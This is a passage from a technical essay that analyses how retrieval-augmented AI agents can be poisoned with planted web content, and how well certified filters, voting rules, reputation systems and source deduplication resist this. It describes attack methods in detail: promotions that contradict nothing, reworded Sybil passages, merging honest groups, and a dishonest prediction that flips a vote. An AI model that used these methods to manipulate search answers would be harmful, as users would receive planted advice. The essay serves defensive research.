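| 2 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 56 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 1 |

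Larger sets have the advantage of diluting a planted text among honest ones. In tests with twelve texts, increasing the set size from three to five lowered the guaranteed limit on movement from 1.16 to 0.90 radians.

To see where that limit comes from, let F(X) be the point the program selects from the honest texts X, and F(X′) the point it selects after an attacker changes some of them. Let R be a radius large enough that the ball around F(X) still contains more than half of the points after any such change. Then

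distance between F(X) and F(X′) ≤ 2R

The smallest ball that contains more than half of the new points has a radius of at most R, and its centre is F(X′). Two groups that each contain more than half of the points must share at least one point. That shared point is within R of both centres, so the centres are at most 2R apart.

The program uses an approximation that raises the limit to 3R. One planted text could be in 21 of the sets, so to find R, the ball must cover 50 of the 56 points to guarantee that at least 29 are clean. Two planted texts could affect 36 sets, so the ball would have to cover 65 points, more than the 56 available.

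### A limit on movement is not a limit on the answer

The guaranteed limits are loose. For Mistral-7B under attack, they averaged between 1.21 and 1.55 radians (69–89°). For Vicuna-7B, they averaged between 1.73 and 2.34 radians (99–134°). Two embeddings 90° apart have a similarity of zero, so the guarantee for Vicuna-7B allows a selected set with no measured similarity to the original.

A tighter limit might not protect the answer either. "Replace the filter every 12 months" and "replace the filter every 3 months" differ by one number, so their embeddings are probably close, but they give the user different advice. The theorem also applies to the selected set as a whole, while the model receives the weighted average. The proof doesn't connect a shift in either one to a change in the answer.

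Assurance that the selected texts are honest requires a further assumption, called separability, that most of the clean sets lie inside some ball and every set with a planted text lies clearly outside it. When introducing their method, Tan and colleagues write that they "do not assume strict geometric separability" and that certification works even when embeddings are very close. Later they combine their guarantee with this kind of assumption to argue that the program selects clean texts, and in an appendix they call the assumption necessary for that purpose.

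The two positions are compatible if they refer to different claims. The limit on movement requires only a clean majority, so it holds wherever the planted text lies. The claim that the program picks honest texts also requires planted texts to be separable from honest ones, and an attacker can try to prevent that by imitating the honest texts. A plot in the paper shows that sets with planted texts lay apart from the clean ones, but those texts came from published attacks that do little to make planted text resemble honest text.

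The measured results are much better than the guarantee. In the main tests, "20% of the retrieved texts" meant one text of eight, since the researchers rounded down. The attacker's answer appeared in 0–9% of responses from GPT-5-mini. It was just as rare in tests that the guarantee doesn't cover. With four planted texts among twenty and sets of three, slightly less than half of the sets are clean (560 of 1,140), but attacks on Mistral-7B still succeeded at most 2% of the time. PRA-RAG may therefore be useful against these attacks, but probably because the planted texts were easy to separate from the rest, which the theorem doesn't guarantee for other attacks.

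Comparing all the sets also becomes slow as the number of texts grows. Mistral-7B took an average of about 6 seconds per question with eight texts and 68 seconds with sixteen. Comparing only a random sample of 200 sets cut the time for sixteen texts to 11 seconds.

### A promotion that contradicts nothing

Both defences rely on the planted text standing out from the honest ones, but a promotion can succeed without standing out. In the Cornell Tech study, for example, a planted sentence led Co-STORM to recommend Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant, when it was asked for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin. Without that sentence, the agent named real ones such as Matt's El Rancho, Suerte and El Naranjo.

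Suppose ReliabilityRAG handled this question with ten documents, each recommending one or two restaurants. Praise for Sol Azteca doesn't contradict praise for Suerte, since a city can have many good restaurants. A perfectly accurate detector would find no contradictions, so the graph would have no lines and the largest set would contain all ten documents. The filter would remove nothing, and the model would read the planted text as it does in ordinary RAG.

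*ReliabilityRAG* argues that a planted document must diverge from the honest ones to have any effect, so the detector can find it. This is true of a false answer to a question with one right answer. But a planted recommendation can differ from all the others without contradicting any of them. The theorem counts every planted document the detector doesn't flag as a missed contradiction, so for such recommendations ε₂ would be close to 100%, and a better detector wouldn't lower it.

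The filter gives almost no protection when the user asks for a list of restaurants. If the user asks for the single best one, the answers contradict each other and the filter works like a vote. Suppose four documents choose Matt's El Rancho, three choose Suerte, two choose El Naranjo, and the planted one chooses Sol Azteca. The program would keep only the four for Matt's El Rancho, dropping the planted document but also five honest ones.

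RADAR, the defence that Chen, Lyu and colleagues propose, also measures how far the answers support each other, but this doesn't solve the problem. It weighs the benefit of keeping each document against its contradictions with the others, so nothing at that stage counts against a document that contradicts no others. A later step removes answers that are very unlike the rest, but it may not remove a planted restaurant recommendation, which would look much like the others.

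PRA-RAG would have a different problem, because the altered extract would probably lie close to the honest ones. The planted sentence was only 12 words long and was attached to a genuine extract from a Reddit page about food in Austin. Separability would then fail, though the limit on movement would still hold. If the extract's position didn't help the program identify it, the program would select it about as often as chance, which is in 21 of the 56 possible sets of three texts, or 37.5%. That would still be better than reading it every time, but the program drops five of the eight texts whatever they contain, so the user would also lose most of the honest recommendations. Neither team tested this kind of promotion, so the actual rates are unknown.

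A rule that requires support from more than one source would exclude the invented restaurant. With ten answers, RobustRAG's keyword threshold is two, so a name that appears in only one of them is left out of the final prompt. The same rule would remove a good new restaurant that only one reviewer had visited.

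## When one author poses as many sources

The limits in the previous sections apply to each planted item. Purifier A's median rating fell below 4 only after eight planted 1-star reviews, and RobustRAG's main certificates cover one planted passage out of ten. If the maker of C can open eight accounts or publish on eight websites, neither limit is much of an obstacle. The limits protect the user only if each author controls one item, and an agent usually sees account names and web addresses, not authors.

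### Why identities are hard to keep apart

The standard analysis of this problem is Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which studied peer-to-peer systems. These systems store copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that one hostile computer can't destroy it, but the protection disappears if one computer poses as all of them. Douceur called this a Sybil attack and distinguished an entity, such as a person or a computer, from the identities it presents.

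Someone who meets a new identity can ask a trusted authority about it, test it directly, or rely on identities already accepted to vouch for it. Douceur proved limits on what the last two methods can achieve without the authority.

A direct test must require work that one entity could not do for two identities at once, such as solving a separate computational puzzle for each within a time limit. The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with 100 times that participant's resources can pass as 100 identities. Everyone must also take the test at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can reuse the same computer to pass it under any number of names, one after another.

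Vouching adds another weakness. Suppose a newcomer needs ten accepted identities to vouch for it. An attacker who gets ten identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with minimal resources can gain extra identities if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest participants, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten and get all 100 identities accepted once each group vouches for the one it tested.

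Douceur concluded that a system without an authority can keep identities distinct only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities simultaneously, and the number of participants who must vouch for an identity exceeds the number who are hostile. He considered these conditions unrealistic in a large system. They are even less realistic on the web, because reviews and articles appear over years and a language model can write one for almost nothing.

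Many systems rely on an authority without mentioning it. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the body that allocates them. Domain names give an agent similar but weaker help, because a holder can have hundreds of names even though the registration system ensures that each name has only one holder. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur offered no method for an authority to ensure that each entity gets only one identity, and in practice someone has to check manually or in person.

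### Voting rules that remove the advantage of extra names

If an agent can't detect extra identities, its designer could look for a voting rule that makes them useless. Economists call a rule false-name-proof if no voter benefits from casting additional votes. Majority voting is not false-name-proof, because a second vote can break a tie.

Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* identifies every voting rule that treats all options alike and never rewards a voter for casting extra votes under false names or for staying away. With two options, the most responsive of these rules picks an option if every vote supports it and otherwise flips a coin, so even a vote of 100 to 1 is decided by a coin flip. If each option gets one vote, each must have a 50% chance of winning, because the rule treats them alike. If more votes for A raised A's chance above 50%, a supporter of A would gain by casting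 them under false names, so the chance has to stay at 50%. The other permitted rules are even less responsive, because they sometimes ignore the votes. With more than two options, the rule must first draw a pair at random and then choose between them in the same way.

This result assumes that extra identities are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let each voter cast one vote for free and charged a cost c for each additional one. The value of winning is 1, so c is the cost as a share of that value. If A has a votes, B has b, and A is level or ahead with neither at zero, the best possible rule chooses A with probability

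P(A) = min{1, 1/2 + c(a − b)}

An option with unanimous support still always wins. With c at 0.15, a five-to-four vote for A gives it a 65% chance of winning, six to four gives it 80%, and a lead of four or more makes its win certain. An extra vote costs 0.15 and raises the voter's chance of winning by at most 0.15, so the voter never gains by casting one. As the number of voters grows, near-ties become rare and the probability that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1. Wagman and Conitzer (2014) later extended the two-option analysis to arbitrary identity costs.

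The rule is much less useful at the prices vendors charge for planted content. The vendor mentioned earlier sold 13 posts for $14, or about $1.08 each. If an agent's recommendation is worth $1,000 to the maker of C, c is about 0.001. A nine-to-one vote for purifier A then gives it a 50.9% chance of winning, and it would need a lead of about 465 votes to be certain to win.

A false-name-proof rule also doesn't protect against an attacker's first identity. At the same prices, A is certain to win with nine votes for it and none against. If a planted vote for C replaces one of the nine, A's chance falls to 50.8%. If the planted vote is added to the nine instead, A's chance falls to 50.9%.

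Coalitions are another problem. With c at 0.15 and two votes on each side, A's two supporters can each cast one extra vote. This raises their chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that resists such groups, but it reflects voters' preferences poorly. If c is 0.1 and A's true support is between one third and two thirds, the rule picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time in a very large vote.

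### Trust measured from a fixed starting point

An agent could also weigh sources by reputation, for example by which sites link to or recommend them. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof. As Traupman explains, a function is symmetric if relabelling the participants leaves the reputations unchanged. The reputations then depend only on the pattern of links.

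Suppose a consumer magazine has the best reputation because 50 respected sites link to it. An attacker can build a fake magazine and 50 fake sites, then copy every link among the originals. A symmetric function scores sites only by their pattern of links, so it gives both magazines the same score.

Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which asymmetric functions are sybilproof. These functions measure trust along paths from a particular starting point. Suppose an agent starts from one magazine it trusts, and each link can carry only a limited amount of trust. If the only link from honest sites to the attacker's sites can carry 2 units, no fake site can receive more than 2, no matter how many times the fake sites link to each other.

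That limit applies to each site's score. If the agent calculates the scores separately and gives one vote to every site that scores at least 1, 3,000 fake sites could all get votes. To limit their combined influence, the agent has to make them share the 2 units.

The starting point also determines which sources can influence the agent. A new blog with no incoming links has no influence, even if its owner is honest, while a planted comment on a trusted forum may inherit the forum's score.

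### The influence limiter

A system that sees how its predictions turn out can judge accounts by their record instead. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a method for sites that predict which items a user will like. Each account has a balance, which limits the harm its next rating could do:

1. A new account starts with a balance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the designer wants to withstand and c is the total damage the designer will accept.
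2. When the account rates an item, the system moves its prediction towards that rating, but only so far that the worst possible increase in error is no larger than the balance.
3. When the user later rates the item, the system adds the improvement in its prediction to the account's balance, or subtracts the harm.

No account can do more net harm than its starting value of c/n, so n accounts together can do at most c. The proof assumes nothing about how many of the other raters are honest.

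In this example, c is 1 and n is 100, so each account starts with 0.01. Error is the squared difference between the predicted probability that the user likes an item and the outcome, which is 1 for "liked" and 0 for "disliked". Before each rating, the prediction is 50%, and the account's rating would move it to 90% if nothing limited it. The table shows how far the rating can move the prediction if the account has always been right.

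| Correct ratings so far | Balance | Prediction moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.020 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.075 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.249 | 71% |
| 7 | 0.628 | 90% |

If an account's first rating is wrong, its balance falls to zero and it loses all influence. An honest newcomer needs seven correct ratings before the system uses the eighth in full, so this protection loses some of the information in the first seven.

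Resnick and Sami proved that this loss grows at most in proportion to log(n/c) for each honest rater. In the example, preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 raises the number of restricted ratings from seven to about fourteen. They also proved that any method with the same guarantee must lose information at this rate in the worst case, because an account that guesses at random can look well informed for a while. As n grows without limit, the system has to discard everything honest raters contribute, so no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts.

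The limit applies to net damage over all items, not to damage on any one item. The maker of C could rate seven other products accurately and then use the balance to promote its purifier. The total would stay within the limit, but the purifier's buyers would get bad advice. The method also measures only the immediate effect of each rating, not how it changes the effect of later ones.

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) later improved on some of this. In its setting, users decide whether to interact with a resource and then learn how well it went. The protocol performs nearly as well as honest users who pool all their data, and adding malicious users does very little damage. Both methods need lasting accounts and regular feedback. A shop has these, but a search agent rarely learns whether the purifier it recommended was any good.

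### Sources that depend on each other without fraud

Honest publishers also turn one source into many when they run near-copies of the same article. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017–2019 and found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the archive and so left out the matches for many articles. Most groups of copies covered two outlets, but 165 covered 11 to 50.

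The researchers classified 150 of the matching pairs. In 52, both outlets had run the same news-agency story. Another 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 from other syndication, 8 from press releases and 1 from an aggregator. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared standard text such as login pages.

Such sources are worth more than one independent source if each adds something, but less than their number suggests. If the errors of any two of n sources have the correlation ρ, the effective number of independent sources is

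n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. With independent errors of variance v, the average of m sources has variance v/m. When each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of n sources has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives n_eff. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources.

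| Correlation ρ | 10 sources count as | 100 sources count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Pages whose errors have a correlation of ρ are never worth more than 1/ρ independent pages, so reading more of them soon stops helping. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, traces the formula behind this limit to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling and shows that it is exact only when the errors are normally distributed, equally large and equally correlated. For yes-or-no reports it is approximate. In the test by Shao and colleagues, three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 were worth 1.702 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.875.

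Bara measured what happens when a program ignores the dependence between estimates drawn from the same source. A small language model read invented company memos and estimated each company's revenue, and a program combined the estimates into a 95% interval. With one estimate, the interval contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, treated as independent, that fell to 26.3%, because the extra estimates made the interval much narrower but added little information. When 16 estimates came from 16 different memos, treating them as independent caused no problem.

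Knowing which estimates shared a memo kept the figure between 85% and 94%. The remaining shortfall was largely due to the model's tendency to misread a memo the same way each time, and correcting for that brought the figure to 94–95%. The experiment used one model and one kind of document, but the lesson applies to any agent that gives the same page to several helpers and counts their reports separately. For example, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) found that agents reading one shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when they voted or when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

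### How models treat copies from several outlets

Metales and colleagues also tested whether language models count copies as confirmations. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The table gives the percentage of claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three outlets, with a note that all are one wire story |
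|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 0 | 71 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 62 | 90 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 61 | 76 | 0 |

Three copies from one invented outlet persuaded Llama no more than a single report did, so the added effect of three reports depended entirely on the outlets having different names. Anyone who can publish under three names could exploit this. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note completely, while the two small models ignored it. All four models are old by late 2026. They also had no other evidence about these people, so the percentages would probably be lower for a well-covered subject.

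A note about origins helps only if it is accurate. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even an unconfirmed claim about a message's origin changes how much weight models give the message. Recognizing that sources share an origin may not stop a model from overcounting them. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models checking medical claims gave too much credit to several reports of the same trial. A program that groups sources by origin before the model reads them avoids relying on the model's judgment.

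### Grouping by text

The simplest way to count by origin is to find sources with nearly the same text and keep one from each group. Metales and colleagues used a detector that compares five-word sequences. It caught 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited the way newspapers edit agency copy, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, found the same weakness with sets of six planted passages. A word-overlap filter flagged every set of near-identical passages but none of the reworded sets. Comparing embeddings worked better. A strict threshold caught 98.6% of the reworded sets but also flagged 12.1% of honest pairs on the same topic, while a looser one caught 85.8% and flagged 1.8%. Once a model read the passages, rewording also raised the share of cases in which the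 attacker's answer appeared from 4.0% to 22.8%.

Bara proves that no comparison of texts can solve the problem completely. Suppose two reports agree, and each is right 70% of the time. The probability that they are right is 70% if one copies the other and 84.5% if they are independent. The reports look identical in both cases, so any single estimate must be off by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them. In a related experiment, Bara grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations. Varying the style of the explanations changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while increasing the actual number of sources from one to four changed it by only 0.04.

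Some clues to a shared source survive rewording, such as the names in a report. Metales and colleagues measured what share of a report's names were missing from an earlier, similar report. AI rewrites usually keep the original names, whereas independent reporters tend to find new ones. This test separated AI rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but identified only 17% of the reports that journalists had derived from a shared source.

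The researchers then inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the model only one report from each detected group. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for copies and 14% for rewrites. It fell only to 34% when the rewrites contained invented details, which make a copy look like new reporting. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

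An attacker can exploit the grouping itself. Many programs, including this detector, put A and C in one group if both resemble B. A planted page that borrows from two honest reviews could merge them into one group, so that their side loses a vote. One planted item could then do more damage than it could under a simple vote count, although Metales and colleagues did not test this attack.

### Grouping by site, owner or account

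An agent can avoid comparing texts by allowing one vote per website. A company then gains no extra votes by filling its own site with favourable pages, but a site with many authors counts as only one source. Suppose five owners praise purifier A on Reddit, and the maker of C publishes one favourable post on each of five other platforms. A and C tie at five votes each if the agent counts posts, but C wins five to one if it counts sites. If the agent instead counts every Reddit account, the maker of C can open five accounts there.

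Grouping by owner would identify the 40 same-owner pairs that Metales and colleagues found, which would be counted as separate sources if grouped only by website. It would miss most of the 52 agency stories, because newspapers with different owners buy the same copy. Ownership records are also incomplete, and an attacker can register sites under different names.

Requiring old accounts makes a sudden attack harder, but it also shuts out honest newcomers. An attacker can still prepare accounts in advance or pay people who already have them. Resnick and Sami mention a market in which companies paid users of the news site Digg to vote for their articles. Those accounts belonged to real people, so checking account age or identity would not have exposed the arrangement.

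Requiring proof of purchase makes each review cost money, much like the cost c in Wagman and Conitzer's rule. If purifier A costs $200, posting the eight bad reviews needed to pull its median below 4 would cost $1,600, unless the buyer can return the purifiers. The protection is weaker against self-promotion, because when the maker of C pays people to buy its own purifier, it gets most of the money back. Proof of purchase also doesn't show that the reviewer formed an independent opinion, and it can't cover magazine tests or forum posts.

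A designer can cap the total weight of related sources instead of keeping only one of them. *Split the Labor* (2026) groups sources that share an author or document history and multiplies each source's weight by 1/(1 + ρ(m − 1)), where m is the size of the group. With ρ at 0.5, a group can never count as more than two sources. This keeps some of the information from partly independent reports. *Split the Labor* states that it has neither fitted ρ to data nor tested the grouping rule, so the rule's value for AI search is unknown.

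A cap works only if the program puts the attacker's sources in the same group. Metales and colleagues describe collusion as an unsolved problem. In collusion, separate outlets agree on a false claim without copying each other. If the maker of C paid five people to write their own reviews, on different sites and from their own accounts, the reviews would pass all of these checks as five sources.

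## When the lone source is right

An agent can seldom tell a planted source from an honest one, so a limit on how far one source can move its conclusion applies to both. A rule that lets no single source change the conclusion also makes the agent ignore an honest source that is right when the others are wrong.

Suppose ten owners of purifier A are satisfied and an eleventh reports that the power supply caught fire. A majority vote would discard the report, and so would RobustRAG's keyword threshold. But the ten good reviews are almost no evidence that the fault doesn't exist. If one unit in 100 has the fault, ten randomly chosen owners would all avoid it 90% of the time.

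Recent corrections have a similar problem, because the error has had longer to spread than the correction. The European Union corrects its published laws by issuing a separate notice, called a corrigendum. The French text of one directive, for example, set a minimum of one year for keeping certain records until a corrigendum changed it to two. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched a large collection of web pages for the errors behind 1,764 such corrections and found at least 124 of them still in circulation, nearly all on sites not run by the EU. Gracia also found 60 officially corrected errors in copies of internet standards. The corrected wording for only two of those 60 also appeared on a page collected after someone had reported the error. An AI model did almost all the reading, so the counts are approximate. An agent that gave every page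 equal weight would often accept the copied error over the one official document that corrects it.

### A cap on a strong source

Suppose that an agent has to choose between A and B, which seem equally likely at first. Four independent sources each favour A by 2 to 1, meaning that each report is twice as likely to appear if A is true as if B is true. A fifth source, such as a detailed laboratory test, favours B by 50 to 1. The odds from independent sources multiply:

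- odds for A from the four sources: 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1
- combined odds for B: 50/16 = 3.125 to 1
- P(B) = 3.125/4.125, or about 76%

Now suppose the designer caps each source at 4 to 1. The four ordinary sources keep their full weight, but the laboratory test drops from 50 to 4. The combined odds become 16/4, or 4 to 1 in favour of A, so the agent considers A 80% likely. If the laboratory test is honest, the cap has made the agent choose the less likely answer.

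The cap reverses the agent's choice only when the two sides are fairly close. With one ordinary source for A, the agent chooses B with or without the cap, and with six it chooses A either way. With two, the cap produces a tie, and with three, four or five, it changes the choice from B to A. The cap also does less harm if the agent knows which sources depend on each other. If the four sources for A are copies of one report, together they count as only 2 to 1 for A, and B stays ahead by 2 to 1 even with the cap.

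Whether the cap helps depends on how likely it is that someone planted the strong source. Let q be that probability before the agent reads the report. A planter who wants the answer B will report B whatever the truth is. An honest author reports B with a probability of 50/51 if B is true and 1/51 if A is true. The correct weight of a report of B is then

[(1 − q) × 50/51 + q] / [(1 − q) × 1/51 + q] = (50 + q)/(1 + 50q)

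| Chance that the strong source is planted (q) | Correct weight for B | Correct probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 to 1 | 76% |
| 1% | 33 to 1 | 68% |
| 4.3% | 16 to 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 8.4 to 1 | 34% |
| 23% | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 11% |

The agent puts B at 76% in every row without the cap and at 20% with it. The cap leads to the worse choice if q is below about 4.3% and the better choice if it is above. When q is 23%, the capped probability is exactly right.

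The same calculation limits the weight any source should get. If an honest source favours B by L to 1, its correct weight is (L + q)/(1 + Lq), which never exceeds 1/q. When q is 1%, even a source that would never be wrong if honest should count for no more than 100 to 1. A fixed cap of 4 to 1 suits sources of which a quarter are planted, and is too strict for most others. Nobody knows q exactly, and it will rise for any type of source that attackers learn is given extra weight.

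### Valid answers with only one document

Counting sources can also exclude an answer that nobody disputes. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a test set built from ambiguous questions. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, 1963 is right for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor of the same name. The test set's 500 questions have an average of 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents each, and about 1.7 of those documents are false or irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

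To study minority answers, the researchers took 200 examples with two valid answers each and removed all false and irrelevant documents. One document supported the first answer throughout, while the number supporting the second rose from one to three. Llama 3.3 70B read all the documents in one prompt, and its score fell by up to 8% as support for the second answer grew. The added documents didn't contradict the first answer, but the model became more likely to leave it out. A majority vote would have dropped the first answer once the second had two documents.

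Wang and colleagues propose MADAM-RAG, a method in which separate copies of a model each read one document and propose an answer. Another model, the aggregator, summarizes the answers and explains which seem valid. The copies then receive this summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds. The method reduced the drop in the 200-example test, probably because one copy of the model always argues for the lone document.

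On the full RAMDocs dataset, the improvement was small. MADAM-RAG raised the share of correct responses from 32.6% to 34.4% with Llama, from 20.6% to 26.4% with Qwen2.5 72B and from 25.0% to 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini. Further rounds made its answers slightly more accurate but led it to omit a few more valid ones. Wang and colleagues consider this worthwhile because false answers can do more harm than missing ones. But when only one source reports a fire, omitting that report may do more harm than repeating a false one.

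MADAM-RAG also does not guarantee protection against planted items. The copies work separately only in the first round. After that, the aggregator's summary can spread a planted claim to all of them. When the researchers added up to three documents supporting the same false answer, the score for reading everything in one prompt fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell, though it was higher at every level.

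Minority answers are also easy to handle when the question is ambiguous. If it could refer to two people, the agent can give both birth years and be right. When a correction to a law has replaced one figure with another, the agent has to choose between them.

### Setting the weight in advance

One reply to the objection is to give each type of source its own limit. If a shop knew that 1% of its reviews with proof of purchase were planted, it could set the limit for each at 100 to 1. If a quarter of the reviews on a forum were planted, the limit there would be 4 to 1. The reliability estimate has to rest on something an attacker can't easily control, such as a long record of accurate reports. Search rank is one candidate, but a comment planted on a popular page gets that page's rank.

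Official records can supply the dates and labels that identify a correction. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 legal passages and asked which version applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage carried its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, those four models chose the corrected version 99–100% of the time. The fifth, Mistral 7B, did so 65% of the time.

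The label accounted for nearly all of the effect, so it matters who writes it. Anyone can publish a page, label it a correction and give it a recent date. A program should therefore take the label from the responsible institution and attach it to the source. EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, already links laws to their corrections, and comparable records exist for internet standards and retracted scientific papers, but not for most product reviews.

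Weighting sources by type can also make an existing bias worse. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) compared models' answers after they read a single document. Depending on the model, 70–85% of the answers were correct when the document was an encyclopedia article, but 37–62% were correct when it was a social-media post. The researchers had verified that every document contained the information needed. The first report of a dangerous fault is more likely to appear in a forum than in an encyclopedia, so models may already underuse such reports before a designer adds any cap.

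### Letting a minority win

Some voting rules can choose a minority answer without advance information about who is reliable. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes the best known of these, the "surprisingly popular" method, designed for groups of people. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

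In one example, most people wrongly answered yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. The people who answered no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be in the minority. Because both groups predicted many yes votes, the average prediction was higher than the actual number. The correct answer, no, was therefore "surprisingly popular", meaning that more people chose it than the average prediction implied.

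To see why this works, suppose 90% of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% if it weren't. People know both percentages but are unsure which applies, so their predictions lie between 60% and 90%. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, the actual share is 60%, which is below the average prediction.

Prelec and colleagues proved that the method always finds the correct answer to a two-option question under certain conditions:

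- The group is infinitely large, and not everyone votes for the correct answer.
- Each person's private evidence is independent of the others', given the truth.
- Everyone knows how the evidence would be distributed in each case, reasons perfectly from their own evidence and reports honestly.

With more than two options, several answers can be more popular than predicted, so the method needs a more complicated formula and further assumptions. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the idea to ranking options.

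Real groups don't meet these conditions, but the method still made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions. The reduction was 48% for questions about state capitals and 14% for general knowledge.

Prelec and colleagues also proved that votes and confidence levels alone can't always identify the correct answer. In their example, two questions get the same responses: two thirds of people answer yes with 67% confidence, and one third answer no with 83% confidence. But the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other. An agent that only counts its sources' answers, or weights them by how confident they sound, therefore can't reliably tell when the minority is right.

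Web pages seldom include predictions of what other pages will say, so an agent usually lacks the information that the method needs. It could instead look for phrases such as "contrary to what most sites report", which suggest that an author knows the common view and has a reason to reject it. However, an attacker can make the same claim, and the planted article in *Synthetic Web* contained one like it.

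One dishonest prediction can do more damage than one dishonest vote. Suppose nine of ten sources choose A, and their average prediction for A is 88%. A is more popular than predicted, so it wins. An attacker then adds a source that votes for B but predicts that 100% will choose A. A's share falls to 9/11, or 82%, while the average prediction rises to 89%, so B wins with two votes out of eleven. Prelec and colleagues warn about this kind of manipulation and suggest a scoring system that rewards honest answers, but an agent cannot reward the people who write the pages it reads.

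### Checking the claim separately

An agent can look for more evidence instead of reweighting what it has. After reading about the fire, it could search for a product recall, a regulator's notice or reports from other owners. In the Bayesian example, each further independent source that strongly favours B counts for 4 to 1 under the cap. A second source makes the odds even, at 16 to 16, and a third makes B 80% likely. The cap therefore raises the number of sources a true claim needs from one to three.

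For a new defect, those confirmations may not exist for weeks, and a user who buys the purifier in the meantime gets no warning. But an attacker who can publish under three names can supply the confirmations at once.

The check also has to use evidence with a different origin. Gracia points out that a reader who compares an answer with the original text of an EU law will find the same error there, because the correction is in a separate document. Rereading the same search results has a similar weakness. In one experiment in *ConflictScore*, four models answered questions from Google results, received a list of the conflicts between those results and answered again. On the questions with conflicts, the models corrected 37–74% of their wrong answers and changed only 2–4% of their right answers to wrong ones. But one of the right answers they changed was a minority view. The model had correctly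 answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because four documents stated that chewing was illegal too.

### Reporting the disagreement

An agent that can't settle a conflict can report it. It could recommend purifier A but mention that one owner out of eleven described a fire and that no other source confirms it. This may be the right response even if the claim is probably false. If missing a real defect is 20 times as bad as giving a needless warning, the agent should warn the user whenever the probability of a defect is above 1/21, or about 5%. The capped source in the Bayesian example left B at 20%, well above that threshold. So a cap can limit how far a lone report moves the recommendation while the answer still mentions the report.

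Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into Conflicts* that when sources conflict, an answer should present both sides of a genuine debate, prefer the newest figure when others are out of date and leave out false information. They tested whether models do this on 458 questions with real Google results. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately to 36.2% of the questions where sources held conflicting opinions. When it failed, it often gave only one side. The share of appropriate responses rose to 73.3% when the model first identified the type of conflict, and to 87.9% when the researchers told it the correct type.

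Identifying the type of conflict was difficult, and the best model got it right 65.3% of the time. The extra step also slightly reduced the share of good responses to questions without a conflict, from 78.4% to 74.7%. The study provides little evidence about planted pages, since only five of the 458 questions involved misinformation. An honest outlier and a planted item are also hard to tell apart at this step, where the model has to decide whether to report a claim or ignore it.

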